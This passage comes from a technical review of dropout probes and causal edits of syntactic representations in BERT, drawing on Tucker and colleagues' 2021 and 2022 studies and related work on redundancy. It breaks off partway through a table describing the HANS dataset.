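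Two exact copies of the depth lie along a single direction. In the stick example, a real change of depth would move the embedding along a diagonal line from (2, 2) to (3, 3), but the edit moves it off the line to (2, 3). The edit fails because the probe and the model weight the two numbers differently, and we cannot determine whether they do from the information in the embedding. For BERT, one would have to compare the probe's weights or gradients with those of the later layers, which the mutual-information experiment did not do.

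The Mask model's embeddings show an overlap of 2.1 nats, yet in 2021 edits through an ordinary distance probe changed the predictions of a larger Mask model as expected. If that larger model was similarly redundant, redundancy alone is not enough to make an edit fail. The experiment covered only depth, at one layer, with one way of splitting the embedding, and it did not examine the distances that had worked best in 2021. Tucker and colleagues claim only that "at least some redundancy is present", which is about as much as their measurement can support.

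### Redundant neurons in other studies

*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, by Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), had already provided independent evidence of redundancy in BERT. They studied the 9,984 numbers, which they called neurons, that BERT-base computes for each word across all its layers, including the input layer. Using about 44,000 tokens from the Penn Treebank, they grouped neurons whose values rose and fell together, and kept one random neuron from each group. Classifiers trained on the remaining neurons were as accurate on average as classifiers trained on all of them, even with 85 percent removed. For XLNet, another language model of similar size, the figure was 92 percent.

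At this setting, a group could include neurons with a correlation of only about 0.3, so those neurons were not close copies of each other. When a stricter setting required correlations of about 0.7, about 95 percent of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent ones. The two-copy argument needs copies within a single embedding, so this result fits it fairly well, although a match between adjacent layers would not count.

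Dalvi and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of neurons that preserved at least 97 percent of a classifier's performance. In BERT, 290 neurons were enough for labeling parts of speech and 750 for dividing a sentence into phrases. This is weaker evidence for redundancy in Tucker and colleagues' sense, because Dalvi and colleagues counted neurons as redundant if they were irrelevant to the task. The thousands of remaining neurons need not contain another copy of the grammatical information.

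Later work on text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector, comes closer to the comparison of halves. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues found in 2025 that randomly removing up to half of the dimensions did little harm to search and classification. But the amount of redundancy varies widely between models. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2 lost very little classification performance with only 8 dimensions, or 0.2 percent of the original number. An older model, E5-large, lost about 13 points with 128 dimensions, or 12.5 percent of the original number.

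Redundant information can be spread throughout a layer rather than stored in two separate blocks. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found, in an image classifier, that many random subsets of a layer's neurons did about as well as the whole layer. If BERT's embeddings are redundant in the same way, almost any split would give two parts with overlapping information, and a probe could use many different combinations of dimensions.

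While all of these studies measured what a classifier can read from a network, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested what a language model uses. It examined six neurons connected with the pattern of "an" followed by a vowel. In the six layers that contain these neurons, the experiment switched off all the others except a group that is always active. It then tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing the six, on 100 prompts, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference, so a researcher who tested them one at a time could have concluded that the model did not use any of them. These neurons belong to different layers, so they are not copies within one embedding, and other groups of neurons were redundant to different degrees.

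## How a dropout probe works

An edit needs a probe that depends on every copy of the parse to be sure of changing the one the model uses. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues tried to solve this by hiding a random share of the embedding from the probe during training, so that no single part was always available. They borrowed this technique, called dropout, from the training of ordinary neural networks.

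### Dropout

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) presents the method as a defense against overfitting, in which a network learns patterns that hold only in its training data. Each training step sets the outputs of a new random set of units to zero. A unit that is useful only in combination with particular other units becomes unreliable, because those others are often missing. Training therefore favors units that are useful in many different combinations.

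A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible subsets of active units, and each subset forms a smaller network. Srivastava and colleagues interpret dropout as training all these networks together with shared weights. After training, they switch every unit on, and the full network's prediction is roughly the average of the smaller networks' predictions.

The full network has more active units than any network had in training, so its sums would be too large without a correction. Srivastava and colleagues multiply the trained weights by the share of units kept. *Dropout*, a documentation page for the widely used software library PyTorch, describes an equivalent method that divides the surviving values by that share during training, so nothing needs correcting afterward. With a dropout rate of 0.4, for instance, a surviving value of 3 becomes 3/0.6 = 5, and the average over many random masks is still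 3.

### The probe of 2022

Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, had already placed dropout in front of a probe in work on image classifiers and simulated agents. Others had trained many linear probes to try to cover more of a network's representation, and dropout seemed likely to bring a similar benefit with one probe. Tucker and colleagues expected dropout to reduce the chance that the probe's gradient would be at right angles to the model's. When the two are at right angles, a small edit that changes the probe's prediction leaves the model's output the same.

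In their study of BERT, Tucker and colleagues first considered a mixture of probes, each trained on a different subset of the activations (the numbers in the embedding). Such a mixture would have to use every copy of the parse, because for each copy, some probes would have no other to learn from. But an embedding of 768 activations has 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, too many to train a probe on each. They instead approximated the mixture by training a single probe with a new random mask for every batch.

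The probe is a three-layer network with dropout only at the input. The dropout layer masks a share α of the 768 inputs, so at α = 0.4 about 460 remain. These pass through two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which replace negative values with zero, and a final layer that predicts depth or distance. Setting α = 0 gives a standard probe of the same size.

Tucker and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer of each model, and repeated the training with five random seeds. They trained for up to 100 passes over the Penn Treebank, stopping early according to the loss on held-out sentences. Earlier work had trained for at most 30 passes, and the longer training made even the probes without dropout more accurate.

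Tucker and colleagues switched dropout off when they edited embeddings, so each gradient came from the whole probe and could change any of the 768 activations. They followed the 2021 editing method, except that they now compared probes at chosen values of the counterfactual loss, the error that remains when editing stops.

### The penalty for a linear probe

Srivastava and colleagues note that the exact effect of dropout on a deep network is hard to write down, but for a linear probe trained with squared error, the effect has a simple formula. The formula derived below is a standard result about linear regression, and *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) gives it in the same rescaled form. Tucker and colleagues do not use it, but it illustrates how dropout can spread a probe's weights.

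Suppose the probe predicts a property s, such as a word's depth, as the sum Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ are the activations and wᵢ the weights. Dropout multiplies each zᵢ by a random factor rᵢ, which is 0 with probability α and 1/(1−α) otherwise. This factor has an average of 1 and a variance of

(1−α) · 1/(1−α)² − 1 = α/(1−α)

On average, then, the masks leave the prediction unchanged, but they add noise to it. Because the factors are independent, the variances of the separate terms add up. The expected squared error, averaged over masks and training examples, is

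loss(w) = E[(s − Σ wᵢzᵢ)²] + α/(1−α) · Σ wᵢ² E[zᵢ²]

The first term is the loss of a standard probe. The second penalizes large weights with strength α/(1−α), which is 0 without dropout, 2/3 at α = 0.4 and 9 at α = 0.9.

Because the penalty squares the weights, it is smaller when the weight is spread across redundant activations. If two activations are identical and have a mean square of 1, weights of 0 and 1 give the same predictions as weights of ½ and ½, so the standard loss is the same for both. But the sum of the squared weights is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, so the dropout penalty is lower for the even split.

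Weight decay, a common alternative, adds a penalty proportional to Σ wᵢ². It also favors sharing, but it doesn't account for the size of the activations. If one activation is ten times as large as another and otherwise identical, it needs only a tenth of the weight to make the same contribution. Its weight decay penalty is then a hundred times smaller, which pushes the probe toward activations with large values. The dropout penalty is the same for both, because the larger E[zᵢ²] exactly cancels the smaller wᵢ². *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows that for linear regression, dropout is equivalent to weight decay applied after rescaling all activations to the same mean square.

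The formula describes an average over masks, but training draws one mask at a time. Clara and colleagues prove that with a fixed learning rate, the weights keep fluctuating around the solution, although their average over many steps converges to it.

The formula is also a weaker guide to nonlinear probes. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) shows that even for linear classifiers, the penalty can fall as weights grow from zero if the features are correlated. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) reports that in deeper networks the penalty can be negative, depends on the correct answers as well as the inputs, and often does not rise steadily with the dropout rate.

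### Two copies with different amounts of noise

Dropout matters most when the copies differ in quality. Suppose an embedding consists of two activations, each the sum of the same signal s and its own independent noise. The signal has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1 in copy 1 and 0.01 in copy 2. The mean squares of the two activations are then 2 and 1.01. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives two equations for the best weights:

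2/(1−α) · w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + 1.01/(1−α) · w₂ = 1

Now edit an embedding in which both copies are 0, so that the probe's prediction is also 0, until the prediction reaches 1. Plain gradient descent changes each copy in proportion to its weight, so the edit ends at wᵢ/(w₁² + w₂²) for each copy:

| α | w₁ | w₂ | Copy 1 after the edit | Copy 2 after the edit | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
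| 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.82 | 1.90 |

The standard probe relies almost entirely on the cleaner copy, so its edit leaves copy 1 unchanged. If the model uses only copy 1, its output hardly changes and the experimenter gets a false negative. The dropout probe moves copy 1 about halfway to the value it should have, which is the benefit Tucker and colleagues were looking for.

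But the dropout edit moves copy 2 much too far, to 1.82, when both copies should be about 1 for a signal of 1. This happens mainly because the penalty shrinks the weights as well as spreading them. The weights now add up to 0.65, so the probe predicts only 0.65 when both copies are 1, and the edit continues until the prediction reaches 1.

Smaller weights also make the probe less accurate. In this example, its mean squared error on unmasked embeddings rises from 0.01 to 0.14. Tucker and colleagues likewise found that dropout made their real probes worse at predicting parses. They concluded that any advantage of dropout in editing must come from something other than better parsing. The example is consistent with their conclusion and suggests two possible sources of the advantage, a better direction and a longer edit.

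Weight decay also spreads the weights. At the same strength of 2/3, it would give weights of 0.19 and 0.48, slightly more even than those from dropout. Tucker and colleagues compared dropout probes with unpenalized ones, so we can't tell from their experiments whether dropout is better than simpler penalties. The title of *Pretty Linear Liars: Unregularized Probes Favor Intervention-Unfaithful Features* (2026) suggests a general problem with probes that have no such penalty. The paper defines a probe as faithful to the extent that an edit through it changes the output as we would expect from the property's true role.

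### Longer edits as a rival explanation

When probes are compared at the same counterfactual loss, their predictions are equally close to the chosen parse, but the embeddings may have moved different distances. In the example, both edits reach a loss of zero, but the dropout edit is almost twice as long. Tucker and colleagues report no edit lengths, so a larger effect on the model's output could come partly from a larger edit.

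Shortening the dropout edit to the length of the standard one separates the effect of its direction from the effect of its length. Copy 1 then ends at 0.29 and copy 2 at 0.98. For a model that uses copy 1, 0.29 is still far better than the standard edit's 0.01, so the direction did improve, but this accounts for only about half of the original movement. For a model that uses copy 2, the full dropout edit moves that copy almost 80 percent further than the standard edit does, entirely because it is longer, so an experimenter would see a larger effect with dropout even though the standard probe had missed nothing the model uses.

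The optimizer also affects this comparison. Tucker and colleagues used Adam for their edits in 2021. With Adam, both copies in the example would move equally, because Adam cancels the fixed ratio between their gradients. Both would end at 1.01 with the standard probe and at 1.53 with the dropout probe, so the standard probe's edit would be almost perfect and dropout would only make the edit larger. The cancellation would be less exact with a three-layer probe, because its gradients change as the embedding changes, but the optimizer's effect is another reason to measure how far each edit moves the embedding. The earlier study of image classifiers and agents used gradient descent with momentum, which would keep the edit direction shown in the table.

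Other researchers have since controlled for vector length in their interventions. For example, *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studied models that infer a rule from examples in their input. Adding a vector along the probe's weights did not change the output. Adding one along the direction in which the activations vary with the target did change it, while random vectors of the same length did not. The probe's weights were almost at right angles to the effective direction.

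In the two-copy example, the signal varies along the diagonal, where both copies change equally. The standard probe's weights are 44 degrees away from the diagonal, and dropout reduces the angle to 29 degrees. So dropout improves the direction of the edit, but an experimenter could also estimate the diagonal directly and edit along it.

*RolloutFaith* (2026) compared two methods for making edits in networks that predict how a video game will continue, and rescaled each method's edits to the length of the other's. In one test on the game Crafter, the better method scored 10.8 points and the other 0.2, but the better method's edits were almost five times as long. Stretching the weaker method's edits to that length lowered its score to −3.4, so length alone could not explain the gap. The same test on dropout probes would take little extra work, since it needs no new training.

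A long edit can also produce an embedding that the model would never compute by itself. The noise in copy 2 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a value of 1.82 is about eight standard deviations from what a signal of 1 normally gives. The standard edit, which looked worse, produces an ordinary embedding, because copy 1 is so noisy that a value near 0 is common when the signal is 1.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains why such embeddings are a problem. They can activate what it calls hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an edit. The output may then change in the expected direction through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

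*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu, 2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. On a task about gender, when certain kinds of planted pathway were present during the search for an edit, 81 to 100 percent of the successful edits worked mainly through those pathways. That search optimized the edits to produce a particular output. Gradient descent through a probe doesn't use the model's output, so it could activate such pathways only by accident.

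### Whether the probe uses every informative activation

Tucker and colleagues argue that a probe that uses every activation informative about syntax must also use all the activations through which the model uses syntax. Editing through such a probe would change the copy of the syntactic information that the model uses, along with the other copies. Dropout encourages a probe to use more of the informative activations, but it does not guarantee that the probe uses all of them or gives each enough weight to matter.

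Under Tucker and colleagues' gradient-based definition of "use", even the standard probe in the example uses both copies, because its weight on copy 1 is 0.01 rather than zero. The edit still fails because that weight is too small. Dropout at α = 0.4 raises the weight on copy 1 to 29 percent of the weight on copy 2. No dropout rate can raise it much above 50 percent, because copy 1 is a poorer predictor on its own. If the model relies on a noisy copy, a dropout probe will still give that copy less weight than the others.

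Unlike a linear probe, a nonlinear probe can also learn a backup rule. Masked activations are exactly zero, so a flexible enough network could learn to rely on copy 2 when it is present and on copy 1 only when copy 2 is missing. Nothing is masked during editing, so the backup rule would contribute nothing to the gradient. If the signal and noise follow normal distributions, a perfectly flexible probe in the example would weight the two copies in the same ratio as the standard probe whenever both are present. At α = 0.4, its edit would have the same direction as the standard probe's and be about 1.7 times as long, because surviving inputs are 1/0.6 times larger in training than in editing. A probe with 768 inputs practically never gets the same mask twice, so it cannot learn a separate rule for each mask, but it could still learn partial backups.

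Some information may be available only from several activations together, and dropout makes it harder for a probe to learn such information. At α = 0.4, two activations both survive the mask 36 percent of the time, and four survive together only 13 percent of the time. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, show that dropout slows the learning of such combinations, and the effect grows with the number of activations involved. They added a category to a text-classification task and made it depend on one, two or three new features all being high. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. If BERT encodes part of the parse in combinations of activations, a dropout probe could miss information that a standard probe would find.

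An edit that covers every informative activation also changes activations that predict the parse only through something correlated with it, such as the identity of a word. So although broader coverage reduces the risk of a false negative, it makes a positive result harder to attribute to syntax.

To check whether a probe covers all the information about the parse, an experimenter can remove the probe's directions from the embeddings and train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe still predicts the parse, the first one missed some of the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that this check is useful even when a removal has a large effect. In small test tasks, removing a single probe direction hurt the networks' performance more than any of 200 control removals of matched size, but the property remained in the activations.

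## Dropout probes on masked words and questions

Tucker and colleagues tested the dropout probe on four versions of BERT-base. Edits changed the outputs of the original Mask model and a QA model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that its passages do not answer. The edits had no clear effect on the other two models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another. Dropout made the edits more effective in the Mask and QA models, including on two kinds of ambiguity for which the 2021 edits had failed.

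### The averaged causal effect

For the QA model, Tucker and colleagues tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. With 12 layers, ten rates, five seeds and two kinds of probe (depth and distance), that makes 1,200 probes. Each probe took about two minutes to train, so training all of them would take about 40 hours on one graphics card.

They reported the results in two ways. Plots by layer show the model's output with the original embeddings, with embeddings edited toward parse A, and with embeddings edited toward parse B. A single number, the causal effect, averages the gap between the two edits over all layers:

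causal effect = (1/K) Σₖ [Pₖ(a | A) − Pₖ(a | B)]

K is the number of layers. Pₖ(a | A) is the probability of the outputs that fit parse A after an edit toward A at layer k, averaged over the sentences in a suite. Pₖ(a | B) is the probability of the same outputs after an edit toward B. The causal effect is zero if the choice of parse makes no difference and positive if the output tends to follow the parse.

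Averaging over layers can hide an effect that appears at only a few of them. A gap of 0.2 at three of 12 layers, and none elsewhere, gives a causal effect of 0.05. The formula also leaves out the unedited output, so the result can be positive even if both edits lower the probability of a, as long as one lowers it less. If a model uses the parse, its unedited output should fall between the two edited ones in the plots by layer.

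Edits to earlier layers usually had larger effects. This is some evidence against the idea that edits fail because later layers restore the original parse. If such repair were widespread, the earliest edits should have the smallest effects, because the most layers remain to undo them. A simpler explanation is that by the later layers, the model has already extracted the information it uses from the parse.

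### The Mask model also responded to depth edits

The Coordination suite for the Mask model contained the same kind of sentence as in 2021, such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". Tucker and colleagues measured the probability of "were", "are" and "as" relative to "was" and "is". "As" belongs with the plural verbs because it also fits the parse in which the man saw both the girl and the dog. Tucker and colleagues report 150 sentences in the NP/Z suite, but their word lists yield only 75 different ones, so they probably counted each sentence once per parse.

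Standard probes gave the same result on Coordination as in 2021. Distance edits shifted the predicted verb in the expected direction, and depth edits had little or no effect. At α = 0.4, both kinds of edit had much larger effects. On both suites, higher dropout rates produced larger average causal effects at a given counterfactual loss. Editing to a lower loss, which takes more gradient steps, also increased the effect. Depth probes followed these trends, but their effects remained smaller than those of distance probes.

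The 2021 study concluded that the Mask model relies on distances rather than depths. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues took the new result as evidence that it also uses a depth-based representation. But depths and distances describe the same tree, so many activations that help predict one should help predict the other. Edits made with a depth probe that uses more of the embedding may therefore also change activations that the model uses for distances. One could check this by applying a distance probe to the embeddings after a depth edit. If the distances had also changed to fit the new parse, the result would not show that the model stores depth separately.

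Even so, the depth probe on the Mask model is the clearest case of a false negative in the 2022 results. The distance edits are separate evidence that the model responds to the parse, and adding dropout to the depth probe produced the missing effect. The QA model can't be checked this way, because its standard distance probes had only a small effect.

### The QA model

Tucker and colleagues gave the QA model three suites of ambiguous sentences:

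| Suite | Example | The two answers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The stranger saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall? | "The men and the women" if the stranger saw that both were tall, or "the women" if the stranger saw the men | 256 |
| RC | The women and the men who were desperate bribed the politician. Who was desperate? | "The women and the men", or "the men" | 192 |
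| NP/VP | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | "The girl", or "the boy" | 256 |

As in 2021, they measured the probability that the answer starts in the first noun phrase. In the Coordination example, "men" and "women" are both plural, so the model cannot use "were" to choose between the two parses.

On Coordination, edits with standard depth probes produced noisy results, and edits with standard distance probes had a small effect. With dropout at α = 0.4, the effects were much larger and varied less between seeds. The difference is clearest at layer 2, where the choice of parse shifted the model's predictions by at most 2 percent with standard distance probes and by roughly 20 percent with distance probes trained at a dropout rate of 0.5.

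The effects on RC and NP/VP were smaller. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the QA model may have learned a weaker causal link for relative clauses and for phrases such as "with the telescope". But with depth probes, every positive dropout rate produced a larger causal effect than no dropout on all three suites.

The sentences may also explain part of the difference. The 2022 NP/VP suite uses only two combinations of verb and object, "saw" with "telescope" and "poked" with "stick". People usually poke things with sticks, so word meanings may favor one answer, as in some of the 2021 sentences. The 256 prompts vary mainly in their nouns and adjectives, so they test this ambiguity more narrowly than 256 more varied prompts would.

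The way the researchers applied the edits could have weakened the effects on all three suites. The QA model receives the question and the sentence together, but the probes had learned to parse single sentences, so Tucker and colleagues edited only the embeddings of the ambiguous sentence. From the first layer onward, BERT can pass information from the sentence into the question's embeddings, which may therefore have kept some information about the original parse. Dropout cannot solve this problem, because it makes the probe use more of the embeddings it receives, and the probe did not receive the question's. Any such leftover information would also help explain why edits at early layers worked better, since less of it would have reached the question's embeddings by then.

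### Higher dropout rates

A wide range of positive dropout rates (α) gave consistent results. With distance probes on the QA Coordination suite, the effect seemed to grow as α rose from 0.1 to 0.4, though Tucker and colleagues say it increased only "to a point".

In the linear example with one noisy and one clean copy, raising α from 0.4 to 0.9 makes the edit more even, increasing the weight on the noisy copy from 29 to 48 percent of the weight on the clean one. But it also makes the edit five times as long, from 1.9 to 9.5. Real probes are not linear, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that results at moderate rates are better evidence than those at high rates for the idea that dropout helps by covering more of the embedding.

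### Dropout made the probes worse at parsing

Dropout is usually used to prevent overfitting, so Tucker and colleagues tested whether dropout probes make better edits because they parse new sentences more accurately. On the Penn Treebank, they measured the correlation between predicted and true distances for distance probes, and how often depth probes found the root of the tree. Adding dropout lowered both scores, with standard deviations below 0.01 over five trials, so they ruled out better parsing as the source of the benefit.

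This control is incomplete because the treebank contains newspaper text, while the edits used short, artificial sentences. A probe could do worse on newspaper text and still be more reliable on sentences unlike those it was trained on. Tucker and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the probes on unambiguous versions of the test sentences.

The lower accuracy is another reason to suspect that longer edits explain part of the effect. A less accurate probe usually starts with a larger error on an unedited sentence, so it may have to move the embedding further than a more accurate probe would to reach a counterfactual loss of 0.05.

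Training the standard probes for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 30 made them more accurate and also increased the effect of the distance probe's edits on the QA model. A larger effect can therefore accompany either higher or lower parsing accuracy, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to which probe will reveal that a model uses syntax.

### What changed between 2021 and 2022

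The 2022 paper describes its QA result as "contrary to prior findings". The two studies differ in several ways besides dropout:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| QA model | BERT-large, fine-tuned on SQuAD | BERT-base, fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 |
| QA suites | RC and NP/VP | Coordination, RC and NP/VP |
| Probe training | Up to 30 epochs | Up to 100 epochs |
| End of editing | After 5,000 updates without improvement | At a chosen counterfactual loss |
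| Main evidence | Significance tests at each layer | Plots by layer and averages over layers, with variation across five seeds |

The largest QA effect in 2022 was on Coordination, which Tucker and colleagues had not tried on the QA model in 2021, so it cannot directly contradict the earlier result. The RC and NP/VP tests are closer to repeats of the 2021 tests, and their effects were smaller.

Poor probe training could explain part of the null result from 2021. In the 2022 experiments on Coordination, even the standard distance probe had a small effect on the QA model, and the effect was smaller when probe training stopped at 30 epochs. Some of the 2021 probes may have been too poorly trained to reveal a similar effect. Missing that effect would still be a false negative, but redundancy would not be needed to explain it.

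The different stopping rules are a less likely explanation. In 2022, edits usually had larger effects when they continued to a lower loss, and under the 2021 rule, edits already ran as far as they could.

The 2022 study also compares probes trained without dropout (α = 0) to probes trained with it, which avoids all of these differences. Both kinds of probe use the same QA model, prompts, layers, probe size and limit on training, and their edits are compared at the same counterfactual loss. This is good evidence that adding dropout increased the effect on that model. However, the edits may differ in length, and the paper does not report their lengths.

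Tucker and colleagues' 2022 results make it more plausible that the 2021 result was a false negative, but they do not show that dropout would have reversed it. The direct test would be to train standard and dropout probes on the 2021 BERT-large model, for the same number of epochs, and run the original RC and NP/VP sentences through the model. Tucker and colleagues did not report this test.

The earlier paper limited its conclusion to the syntactic information its probes could detect, so a positive result with a different probe does not contradict it. In a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Using Principles from Cognitive Science to Analyze and Guide Language-Related Neural Networks*, Tucker summarized the work as showing that some but not all models use representations of syntax.

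### Differences between fine-tuned models

The 2022 experiments used five seeds to vary the probes, but all the QA probes used the same fine-tuned model. The result therefore did not depend on one lucky probe, but another QA model might respond differently.

Fine-tuned models can differ widely in how they handle syntax even when they perform about equally well on their main task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test examples, accuracy always fell between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. They then tested the models on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

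BERT-large may also be less consistent than BERT-base. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each model on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Correcting for the limited size of the test set reduced these estimates to 0.21 and 2.08 points.

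Models trained from scratch can differ even more sharply. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small language models that learned to form questions, using either a rule based on the sentence's hierarchical structure or one based on word order. Under one training setup, the six-layer models differed only in their random seeds, yet most followed the structural rule on every test sentence and some never followed it.

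So the 2021 and 2022 QA models may have given different results because one relied on syntax more than the other. To separate this from the effect of the probe, researchers would need to repeat the comparison on several fine-tuned copies of both BERT sizes.

Behavioral tests offer some evidence that QA models of both sizes are sensitive to sentence structure. Irwin, Wilson and Marantz (2023), in *BERT Shows Garden Path Effects*, tested BERT-base and BERT-large models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 with sentences such as "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team". In this sentence, someone tossed the ball to the player, and the main verb is "interfered". When asked what the subject of the main clause did, BERT-base answered correctly 30 percent of the time and BERT-large 2.5 percent. Adding "who was" before "tossed", which makes the structure clear, raised accuracy to 80 percent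 for BERT-base and 87.5 percent for BERT-large.

That makes it less likely that the 2021 model ignored sentence structure entirely, but the added words could also have helped as a surface cue. The two sizes also differed on particular questions, although their averages over all the questions were close, at 78.5 percent for BERT-base and 82.4 percent for BERT-large. In "The other team interfered with the player tossed the ball", the relative clause "tossed the ball" describes the player. BERT-base identified the noun that such a clause describes 37.5 percent of the time, and BERT-large did so 82.5 percent of the time. The success of an edit in one size is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in the other.

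### A similar null result with another method

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) found a contrast like the one from 2021 in a different kind of model, Google's Gemma-2-2b, which reads from left to right. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features detected subjects or objects and influenced how the model continued ambiguous fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill".

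Hanna and Mueller then gave the model complete sentences with yes-or-no questions, such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled. Did the boy feed the chicken?" It answered 83.3 percent of the questions correctly for one type of ambiguity and 70.9 percent for the other, where guessing would give 50 percent. The features that mattered for its answers had almost no overlap with those that had mattered for its continuations (0 percent for one type and 0.2 percent for the other). Turning the earlier subject and object features up or down had little effect on the model's accuracy, and many of the features that influenced its answers simply favored "Yes" or "No".

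This supports the possibility that a model uses syntax to predict words but relies on other information to answer questions. It does not prove it, because Hanna and Mueller edited only the features they had selected. They note that fully reproducing Gemma's behavior would take more than 1,000 features. The model may have used sentence structure through features they did not select, much as the 2021 QA model may have used a part of its embeddings that the probes did not cover.

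## Supplying the correct parse, and the models that did not respond

The ambiguous sentences have no single right answer, so edits could change the QA model's answers but not improve them. To test for improvement, Tucker and colleagues also wrote questions whose one correct answer depends on grammar, and edited the embeddings toward the correct parse. These edits raised the QA model's scores, usually by more when they used dropout probes. The two NLI models did not respond to either kind of edit.

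### Writing the correct parse into the QA model

The test had 288 prompts, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The singular "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet, whereas "were" would make it the keys. Of the two possible answers in each prompt, one is singular and the other plural, so the verb always determines which is correct. Tucker and colleagues took the correct parse from the template that generated each sentence and used distance probes to edit the embeddings toward it.

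They scored the answers by exact match, which counts only answers identical to the correct one, and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the correct answer is "the keys" and the model marks "the keys by the cabinet", exact match gives no credit and F1 gives about half.

To choose a layer to edit, they built a small validation suite from the same template with new words. They tried layers 1 to 7, dropout rates from 0 to 0.3, and four values of the counterfactual loss, and chose layer 4. Its scores (F1 / exact match) were:

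| Dropout rate | Loss 0.3 (lightest edit) | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.05 (most thorough edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 / 60.9 | 71.9 / 59.4 | 72.6 / 60.4 | 71.9 / 62.5 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 / 60.9 | 72.7 / 60.9 | 72.7 / 60.9 | 75.8 / 64.1 |
| 0.2 | 75.0 / 64.1 | 75.8 / 65.6 | 75.0 / 65.6 | 74.2 / 65.6 |
| 0.3 | 75.8 / 65.6 | 75.0 / 65.6 | 71.9 / 64.1 | 67.2 / 59.4 |

The standard probe's best exact-match score was 62.5, compared with 65.6 for the probe with a dropout rate of 0.2. Nearly all the exact-match scores are multiples of 1/64, so the suite probably had 64 prompts, which would make these scores 40 and 42 correct answers. The lightest edits with the same two probes were also two answers apart. Tucker and colleagues write that all probes did best at layer 4, but the standard probe did at least as well at layer 5, with 73.4 / 62.5.

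More thorough edits usually lowered F1, which was worse at a loss of 0.05 than at 0.3 in 23 of the 28 combinations of layer and dropout rate. In the ambiguity tests, by contrast, editing to a lower loss usually increased the effect. Perhaps the first part of an edit supplies most of the useful information and the rest does some damage. The validation results include no score for unedited embeddings, so they do not show how much even the lightest edits helped.

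On the 288 test prompts, higher dropout rates usually brought larger gains, but the highest rates did worse at the lowest losses. Tucker and colleagues guess that those edits produced embeddings outside the model's normal range.

### What the gain shows

The correct parse contains much of the answer, because it links "green" to the noun it describes and the question asks what was green. The gain suggests that the later layers can use this link once it is in the embeddings, but it does not show that the model could have worked out the link by itself. Anyone using the method on new text would need a parser that gets such links right.

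The edit could have helped by correcting a wrong parse or by strengthening a correct one that the model underused. To find out which, one could check whether parses read from the unedited embeddings are more accurate on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong. Giulianelli and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their LSTM. In one part of the network, probes identified the verb's number with 91 percent accuracy when the network went on to prefer the correct verb, but only 65 percent when it did not. That suggests the network's errors came partly from a faulty representation, which their edit could repair.

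They also checked whether the edit disturbed the network's other predictions. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The edit lowered the log probability of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and barely changed those of "suggests" and the earlier words. Tucker and colleagues report no similar check on ordinary questions for the QA model.

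The gain could also have a cause unrelated to syntax. If the unedited model often answered "the keys by the cabinet", any edit that made it pick a single noun would raise exact match, even if the model picked at random. Editing the same prompts toward the wrong parse would test this, because scores should fall if the gain depends on syntax. They probably would fall, since the two parses shifted the QA model's answers in different directions in the ambiguity results.

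### The HANS dataset

An NLI model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). A common training set is MNLI, with about 393,000 pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on it learn shortcuts instead of the meaning of sentence structure. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect three of them:

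| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | A premise and hypothesis for which it fails |
|---|---|
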